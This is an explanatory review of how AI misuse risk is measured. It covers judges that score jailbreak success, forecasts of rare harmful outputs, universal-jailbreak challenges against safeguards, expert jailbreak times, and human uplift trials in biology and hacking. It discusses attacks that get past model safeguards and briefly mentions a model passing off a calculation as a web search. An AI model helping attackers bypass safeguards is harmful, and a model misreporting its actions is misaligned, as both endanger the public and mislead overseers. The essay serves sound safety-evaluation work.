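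The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. The labels behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which excludes the obvious refusals that raise judges' measured accuracy. Its figures therefore describe performance on difficult cases, not error rates for a whole test. They still matter for reported successes, because every reported success is a response that some judge flagged. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

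False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of a perfectly safe system's responses, and its errors are independent. If a tester makes 50 attempts at each goal and counts any flagged response as a success, the reported success rate will be about 39%. A test with many attempts therefore needs a much more accurate judge than a test with one.

### Harmful answers that help nobody

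Judges sometimes disagree because they define success differently. Wan and colleagues distinguish complying with an instruction from producing something that could cause harm. In their example, a model asked for fake news writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack. Of the 76 papers they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none.

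An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues found that one family of attacks succeeded in 96% of cases when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when a judge graded the answers. When they read 50 of the responses from one model, 31 only restated the request. In a separate experiment, they sent 50 unaltered requests 100 times each. Every request eventually got a response without a refusal phrase, but the grading judge counted success on only half of them, and one researcher's informal reading put the share at about 42%.

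Their grading judge used a scheme from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who had found that earlier judges greatly overstated success compared with human readers. A refusal scores zero. Otherwise the judge rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is

**(specific + convincing − 2) ÷ 8**

A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, which Nguyen and colleagues would count as a success because it is above 0.5. Scoring responses this way is a clear improvement on checking for refusals. But a convincing answer may still be wrong, and an attacker who follows wrong instructions may fail.

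Checking whether dangerous instructions work is difficult and sometimes illegal. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mainly in mathematics and biology. They then attacked the models and checked the answers. Some attacks left accuracy almost unchanged, while the worst reduced it by 92%, which would take a model from 94% to about 8% on school mathematics questions. Attacks with similar success rates could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so the success rate was a poor guide to whether the answers were correct.

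Relying on this loss as a safeguard would be risky. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models at Anthropic and found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6. Nikolić and colleagues had not found smaller losses in larger models, but they tested an older generation. Both studies used questions with short, checkable answers, which are a proxy for the long practical work that a weapon would require.

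### One system, one protocol

Rates are more trustworthy when a developer compares two versions of one system using the same prompts, attempts, settings and judge, because many of the problems above then affect both results alike. If the judge's error rates also stay the same, the reported change equals the true change multiplied by (*c* − *w*). Suppose a new safeguard cuts system B's true rate from 20% to 10%. With the judge in the table, the reported rate would fall from 42% to 36%, which is the right direction but makes the safeguard look much less effective than it is.

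Even an inaccurate judge can also detect large differences in attack success rate. All eight judges in the test by Wan and colleagues rated one attack as far more successful than another, though their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. Oathout and colleagues found a rate of 44% for the leading open-weight model and under 1% for the best closed ones. Judge error alone is unlikely to explain that difference, because the judge would have had to flag over two-fifths of the open model's harmless responses by mistake or miss nearly all the harmful responses from the closed models. Judge error could more plausibly explain a difference of three or four points.

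Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a standard set-up isn't enough to compare versions of a model, because a new version can change how often the judge errs. A judge that reacts to the word "bomb" might give a worse score to a version that explains its refusals at greater length. Developers can also train a new version on the test prompts, deliberately or not, which improves its score without making it safer against anything else. Rechecking the judge by hand for each version would deal with the first problem, and fresh prompts would help with the second. Neither would show what happens when attackers drop the methods in the protocol and look for new ones.

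### Scale's case for realistic tests

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Scale AI, argues that red teams should test products against clear safety specifications instead of abstract ideas of harm. A tool for novelists may need to write violent scenes that a mathematics tutor for children should refuse, so the same response can be a successful attack on one product and normal behavior in the other. A written specification gives the judge a definite standard, which many of the papers in Wan and colleagues' review lacked.

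They also want testers to imitate what attackers can really do. People hold conversations with chatbots, and models that resist single messages often comply over several turns. (Scale's own hacking test, published the following year, still used single messages.) Attackers on a company's platform have limited attempts, because the company may ban them or fix the weakness. In the earlier example with a 2% chance per attempt, a ban after five attempts would cut an attacker's chance of success from 64% to about 10%, unless they opened new accounts. A single success rate would hide the difference between these attackers and people running open-weight models at home, who face no such limit. Wang and colleagues say that tests of open-weight models should also assume attackers can retrain them.

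This is why they ask red teams to test the whole system, including the monitoring that detects malicious users and the staff who respond. When harm builds up over many requests, a company can tolerate some bad responses if it catches the user soon enough. That reasoning doesn't hold when a single response could contribute to a catastrophe.

Wang and colleagues are wary of attack success rates. A red team that tries only one attack, and succeeds, will report a success rate of 100%. If it also tries 99 attacks that fail, it will report 1%, although the model is just as vulnerable. Wang and colleagues add that one set of instructions for a biological weapon may matter more than a hundred minor policy violations, but a success rate counts every successful attack equally unless testers weight them.

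Under their proposal, the developer's own policy defines a successful attack, so a developer can lower its attack success rate by permitting more. They partly concede this problem. They accept that researchers who want to assess risks to society need a definition of harm that doesn't depend on each company's rules, but doubt that people will easily agree on one. For some kinds of misuse, there is little disagreement. For example, a student whose classmate makes a nude picture of them suffers the same harm whether or not the developer's policy allowed it.

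## Estimating rare failures among millions of requests

Sometimes a model produces nothing harmful in a test. But people send language models billions of requests a day, so a failure too rare to appear in the test could still happen many times a day after release.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a share *p* of requests, and testers send it *n* independent requests of the same kind. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual way to set an upper bound on *p* is to find the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. For large *n* this is approximately

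**upper bound on p = 3 ÷ n**

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", 1,000 trials without a failure leave a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%. Over 10 million similar requests, that allows up to 30,000 failures.

The real number could be much lower, or zero. But a model that fails once in 5,000 requests would pass the same test without a failure about 82% of the time, so testers could easily mistake it for a model that never fails. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in 10 million, they would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

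The rule also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only 76%, as in the earlier example of system A, the bound rises to about 0.4%. The trials must also be independent, so testers learn less from 1,000 prompts that rephrase the same 20 ideas than from 1,000 unrelated ones.

OpenAI tests new models on "challenging prompts", which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Four successive GPT-5 models had no failures on the prompts about extremism. But Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that the rate of extremist output in ChatGPT changed with each model, from 0.1 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1, 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The lowest rate must rest on very few cases. The highest would mean about 460 such responses in every 10 million.

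### Forecasting from the worst requests

Testers can learn more from a test that finds no failures by measuring how close each request came to producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such measurements to forecast failures among far more requests than it tests.

The estimate starts with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a response will show the harmful behavior. A request that the model refuses 99 times in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1%, although a tester who sent it once would probably record a refusal. Testers can estimate the probability by sampling many responses. For one particular answer, they can instead calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

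Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues look at how these grow as the number of requests increases. Let *Q(n)* be the level that only one request in *n* reaches. It is roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among *n* requests. They found that it tends to follow a power law:

**−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)**

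where *C* and *k* are constants that testers estimate from the ten highest-scoring requests in the test. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same proportion. In this invented example it shrinks by a third each time.

| Requests | Highest elicitation probability to expect | As a power of ten | How testers know |
|---|---|---|---|
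| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | −2.67 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | −1.78 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | −1.19 | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the forecast is that among a million requests, one will probably produce a failure about once in every 15 tries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, makes the power law likely under fairly general conditions but doesn't guarantee it for any particular model.

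Testers can use the same curve to estimate the chance of at least one failure when many people each send one request. As with repeated attempts at a single request, this chance can be high even if each request is unlikely to cause a failure. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 86%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve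 to all the requests instead of the top ten. This is an advantage because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off.

Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which is easy to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 requests per substance, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would work more than half the time. This is encouraging, although a response containing the right keyword can still be useless.

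Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold. They think the method could extend to billions of requests with only slightly more extrapolation. This seems optimistic, because ten requests determine the whole curve and, as they acknowledge, a different test set could produce a different curve.

### Measuring very small probabilities directly

Jones and colleagues mostly relied on fixed sentences because sampling takes a lot of compute. If a model responds harmfully to a request once in 10,000 times, a tester needs tens of thousands of responses to measure that rate with any precision. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a method that uses less compute to measure the probability of any harmful response to a given request.

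They make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activity so that it refuses less. They sample responses from the copy, and a judge marks each one as harmful or harmless. Each harmful response then counts only as much as its probability under the original model warrants:

**estimated probability = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy]**

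Suppose the original gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the copy once in five, and that each harmful response is 2,000 times as likely under the copy. Among 500 responses from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000, so they add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original's rate of 1 in 10,000. A tester who took 500 responses from the original would probably have seen no harmful ones.

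This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The researchers tested it on five fairly small open-weight models with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when each was tried once, but to 74% at least once when each was tried 10,000 times. Estimates for the rarest failures are hard to check, because even 10,000 samples are too few to confirm a probability of one in a million.

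The method also showed that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million. With the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, it was about one in five. A tester with a very precise estimate for the original question would still know almost nothing about the risk from other wordings.

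Testers therefore need estimates for many requests, which they can use in a forecast like the one by Jones and colleagues. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes the same combination but estimates the probabilities differently. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they split the requests at random, so nearly every request in the second group had a rewording in the first. Predicting the response to an entirely new kind of request would be much harder.

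Their method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help. It also gives only the probability of a rare failure, and a developer who wants to fix the failure needs examples of it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested ways of training a model to produce likely examples of a rare behavior. None of the earlier methods beat collecting real examples by brute force and training on those.

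### When later requests differ from the tests

Both methods assume that people will later send the same mix of requests as the testers did. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails.

For ordinary use, a developer can test a new model on requests close to those it will receive. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had a new model write a replacement. They used the share of new responses that broke the rules as a forecast. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, and the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of them. Forecasts based on challenging prompts were right in seven, little better than a coin toss.

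The forecasts of the rates themselves were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that the rates would not change from the previous model. One kind of misbehavior, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search, was 21 times as common as predicted. The method also can't reliably detect very rare failures, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

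Attackers who adapt are a more serious problem because they search for requests that work and then reuse them. Suppose a model fails on one in 10,000 harmful requests in a test. If people later send 10 million similar requests, the developer should expect about 1,000 failures. But if one attacker finds a wording that works half the time and posts it online, 20,000 copied requests will add about 10,000 more failures, even if the model has not changed and every measurement in the test was correct.

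Testers could search for such wordings themselves, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find a failure that nobody would ever come across, or miss one by looking in the wrong place. They also suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. This seems the better answer to adaptation, because new attack methods would start to appear in the data, though perhaps only after someone had succeeded with them.

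### Two clean results and what followed

In February 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported a test of a safeguard that screens requests and responses for dangerous scientific knowledge. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat a prototype. Success meant finding a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and no participant found one.

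Anthropic then ran a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline universal one. The company counted 339 participants who passed at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

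The rule of three suggests that the first test was not wrong. With no successes among 183 people, the 95% upper bound on the share who could succeed is about 1.6%. In the public challenge, 1.2% of the 339 participants got through every question and 0.3% did so with a universal jailbreak. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed, but both rates are below the bound, so the lack of successes in 3,000 hours of the first test did not show that nobody could succeed.

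The public challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the safeguard unchanged all week, although in normal use the company could investigate people who kept triggering the safeguard and fix the weaknesses those people found.

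A red-teaming test is easier to pass if only universal jailbreaks count as failures. The programmer Simon Willison objected at the time that a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. His objection became more relevant in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new model Claude Fable 5, and the company had to switch it off for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government issued the order because of a method for bypassing the model's safeguards.

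In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours on those safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It said the newly reported method had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could find without any bypass. If so, the testers' finding still held, because it concerned universal jailbreaks and not narrow methods like this one. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic restored access about three weeks later with a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to the known method, and attackers will presumably try others.

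### How long it takes an expert to break in

Since testers usually get past a system's safeguards, some now report how long it took. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer forbidden questions about biology, and more than seven hours for the second.

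This is a large improvement, but the two times measure somewhat different things. The expert found and applied an already public weakness in the first case but had to invent a new method in the second. If someone published the new method, the next attacker might need only minutes, at least until the company fixed the weakness.

Timing a single success also gives a very imprecise estimate of the average time needed. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in every hour of work, one success after seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. Repeating the test with several experts would narrow this range greatly.

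Progress has been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. UK AISI found hardly any relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Resistance seems to depend instead on how much work the company has put into defending against each kind of request.

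The latest results are harder to compare because *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, measures cost instead of time. Testers found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the strongest and weakest of four models differed by more than a hundredfold. This is a good way to report a clean result because it states the limit of the testers' evidence.

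UK AISI seems to have had an easier time jailbreaking GPT-5.6. The security vendor Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The two results may not conflict, since OpenAI fixed the reported attacks before release. UK AISI may also have had better access. For earlier tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, and the reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports much greater resistance to jailbreaks but gives no figure for expert time.

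Ordinary offenders lack this access and usually have less skill. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, and companies may ban offenders while they try. But they may still succeed by copying methods that others have found or by being patient, like the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

Breaking the safeguards also may not be the hardest part for an offender. As UK AISI notes, a model that complies may still give wrong information, or information a novice can't use.

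## Trials of what people can do with a model's help

Uplift trials directly test whether people can act on a model's answers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such trials should be standard practice. They point out that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns what a user could have done with it.

### Three conditions and a ratio

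They recommend testing at least three conditions: people working with a search engine and their other usual tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Uplift is then a ratio:

**U = people's performance with AI ÷ people's performance without AI**

If 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, U is 2. The AI-alone condition shows whether the people contributed anything. If the model does as well alone as people do with its help, they may only be passing on its answers, and less skilled users might do equally well.

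U is hard to interpret when hardly anyone succeeds without AI. If nobody does, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues call a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the highest level of scrutiny. That scrutiny makes sense if the task really is impossible without the model, but a small trial can't show whether success without it is impossible or just rare. By the rule of three, if none of 50 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%, and one lucky success in the AI group would make U infinite.

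The ratio also doesn't show how many successes the model adds. U is 5 whether the success rate rises from 1% to 5% or from 10% to 50%, but the model adds four successes per 100 people in the first case and 40 in the second. The added harm depends on the extra successes, so a trial should report both success rates as well as U.

### What a small trial can show

Suppose 5 of 50 people succeed without AI and 8 of 50 succeed with it. U is 1.6, which sounds worrying. The difference is 6 percentage points, and a 95% interval gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data:

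**(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) ÷ n]**

Here *p₀* is 0.10, *p₁* is 0.16 and *n*, the number of people in each group, is 50. The interval runs from about −7 to +19 percentage points. The model may have made people slightly worse at the task, or it may have nearly tripled their success rate, so we can't conclude from this trial that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

A developer could still truthfully announce that the trial found "no significant difference". Vaccaro and colleagues say that before treating such a result as reassuring, researchers should run an equivalence test. This means setting a limit in advance, the smallest increase that would matter, and then checking whether the data rule out an increase that large. In this example, the interval for U runs from about 0.6 to 4.6, so the data narrowly rule out a fivefold increase but not a doubling. Whether the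 trial counts as evidence of safety therefore depends on the limit, which is a good reason to set it before anyone sees the results.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern, and give a U of 5 as an example. By a standard approximation, detecting a U of 5 takes about 30 people per group if 10% succeed without AI, but about 470 if only 1% do. Detecting a rise from 10% to 16% as reliably would take about 800 per group. Most trials are much smaller. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials, and the median trial they discussed had 110 participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, sensibly recommends that developers state what a trial was and wasn't large enough to show.

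### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the option of also using the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

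Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use as a tool. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

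The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. U was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If just two fewer people had succeeded without AI, U would have been about 1.3.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. Their forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it were also too optimistic. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, but its results make a tripling of the success rate unlikely.

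Other results suggest that the models gave some help, probably by getting people further through a task but seldom by helping them finish it. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated a U of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

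Trials use volunteers rather than determined attackers, and Paskov and colleagues report that researchers often can't recruit the people they most want to study. Hong and colleagues' participants worked four hours a day and could not study the tasks at home, whereas an attacker might practise for a year. But the trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. These differences could raise or lower success rates in both groups, and nobody knows how they would affect U.

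It is also hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with drug trials, where people who don't get the drug usually can't obtain it elsewhere. In the laboratory trial, four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Separating the groups will become harder as search engines and other everyday tools incorporate AI.

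### Large gains on a screen

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect in another trial. Novices worked on computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Their accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. On questions about practical virology problems, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%.

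Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, with and without AI. The rise in accuracy corresponds to a U of about 3.5. Only ten people did the multiple-choice and short written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 did the programming and long design tasks. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI helped these participants with these questions, but weaker evidence of how much it would help novices in general.

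Both trials' results can be right because they measured different things. In a test on a screen, participants only have to give an answer, which they can copy from a model. In one test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%, so many would have done better to copy its answers. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out what the model suggests. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, draws a similar distinction between better knowledge and "real uplift" in laboratory work.

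AI did not help with every computer-based task either. On a long virology design problem, participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, which may have removed much of the advantage of using a model to find information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is hard to interpret.

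Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure is the share whose written responses gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than participants saying they had little difficulty. Many of the questions also have legitimate uses, so developers may not have meant their safeguards to block them.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

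The need for practical skill may not keep protecting against misuse as models improve, though the laboratory result might suggest it will. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models, focusing on the task of assembling DNA.

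To complete that task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, so not all of the failures were in the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29).

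The models had often given bad advice about which pieces to use. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift. But better advice might not have given everyone a 41% chance, because the 29 who got that far may also have been better at laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues' trial illustrates the objection that trials are too slow. Its participants finished in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Models can also change during a trial. Two new models became available to the AI group in August, and a researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model in another study had begun refusing more requests after an update. Developers could prevent these changes by keeping a fixed version available, but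 researchers would still need new participants for every new model.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using earlier trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting U for a new model from its scores. They would keep full trials for spot checks and for models with a worrying prediction. There is little data to learn from so far, as their review lists only nine earlier evaluations, four of which published no figures from which to calculate U. The models in the laboratory trial also did very well on biology benchmarks, so a prediction based on those scores could easily have been too high. The method may help developers choose which models to test first, but it can't yet replace full trials.

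### Expert-level answers without uplift

A trial at Amazon makes it possible to compare the quality of a model's answers with the uplift it gives. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological or radiological attacks, or the smuggling of nuclear material. Participants played an attacker with a given life story, motive and budget. The budget was $7,500 in every scenario except the nuclear one. Some participants used an unreleased model from the start and others used only the internet. Another group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with the model.

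The experts also rated the model's instructions as at least equal to an expert's teaching in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones. But only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the trial's criteria for uplift. A red team that graded only the model's answers would have judged the two dangers about equal.

The trial may have missed some uplift because its criteria were strict. A score had to improve by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of its scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Gupta and colleagues also applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues advise against relying on such corrections, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. The chemical plans improved somewhat on operational measures when revised, but not enough to meet the criteria.

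Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from the extra time. The comparison of new plans doesn't have this flaw, and requiring uplift in both comparisons gives some protection against a false alarm. But nobody carried out the plans, so all the scores are expert predictions of what would have happened.

### Breaking into a test network

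Trials of hacking can be more realistic because people can legally attack a network built for the purpose. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network, and they had to break into its outer part before they could reach most of it.

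Thirteen of the 20 people with AI got results against the internal machines, compared with three of the 20 without it. U was 4.3, and the difference was 50 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from 24 to 76. This trial was much smaller than the laboratory trial, but the effect was large enough to show clearly.

Yu and colleagues also let the AI attack the network alone, the third condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. It scored 76 points for the weaknesses it found, compared with an average of 66 for people with AI and 27 for people without it. People added nothing by that measure, but most people with AI got into an internal machine and the AI alone never did. The AI had only one run, so a second might have gone differently. The highest score, 158, came from someone working without AI.

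The participants already had some penetration testing experience, so the result may not apply to novices. The scores also don't measure whether a company's defenders would have noticed and stopped the attack.

Within each of these trials, U depends heavily on which outcome the researchers choose:

| Trial and outcome | Without AI | With AI | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
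| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| Computer-based biology: virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Computer-based biology: virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| Hacking: average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 2.5 |
| Hacking: reaching internal machines | 15% | 65% | 4.3 |

Researchers who picked an outcome after seeing the results could make the same model look harmless or alarming. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, which Vaccaro and colleagues consider essential. Vaccaro and colleagues also favor U because it has no units, so researchers can use it to compare very different tasks. These comparisons still depend on how the tasks are scored. For the hacking scores, Yu and colleagues gave eight points for the most serious weaknesses and one for the least serious, and a different scale would have produced a different U.

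### Can a safe task stand in for a dangerous one?

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use a proxy task, a safe or legal substitute for the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the real task. Experts would rate tasks on features such as complexity, the knowledge and materials required, and how easily others could detect the work. Researchers would use the ratings to calculate how similar two tasks are. They would then run trials on many pairs to learn how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other.

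In an invented example, the proxy is designing a method for making a harmless protein, and the real task is planning how to acquire dangerous biological materials. The tasks have a similarity of 0.78, which gives the proxy an 88% chance of being valid. The standard for validity is weak, since it requires only a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the real task. At that minimum, the proxy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the real task.

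The more basic difficulty is that checking a proxy requires a trial of the real task. Researchers can run one for legal tasks, but for weapons they would have to assume that the proxy relates to the real task in the same way. The two biology trials give reason for caution about that assumption. U was about 3.5 for answering questions about laboratory work but 0.8 for the core laboratory tasks, even though both involve much of the same knowledge.

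Even a good proxy covers only one route to an attack. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. An attacker can choose the route on which the model helps most, which may not be the one researchers chose before the trial.

Proxies are less of a problem for cyberattacks, since breaking into a test network takes many of the same actions as breaking into a real one. Such a trial would add little for sexual images of real people, because making them with a model takes no skill. Testing for these images is difficult because testers may break the law by producing them.

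## Testing image models for sexual abuse imagery within the law

Laws against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) generally prevent red teams from using the most direct test of whether an image model will produce it, which is to request it. Making or possessing CSAM is generally an offence, even for a tester who wants to prevent it. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation without Generation* that in several jurisdictions, including the United States, even trying to make it is unlawful, whether or not the model complies. Red teams therefore can't request CSAM and count how often the model produces it, as they can when they ask a chatbot for a bomb plan.

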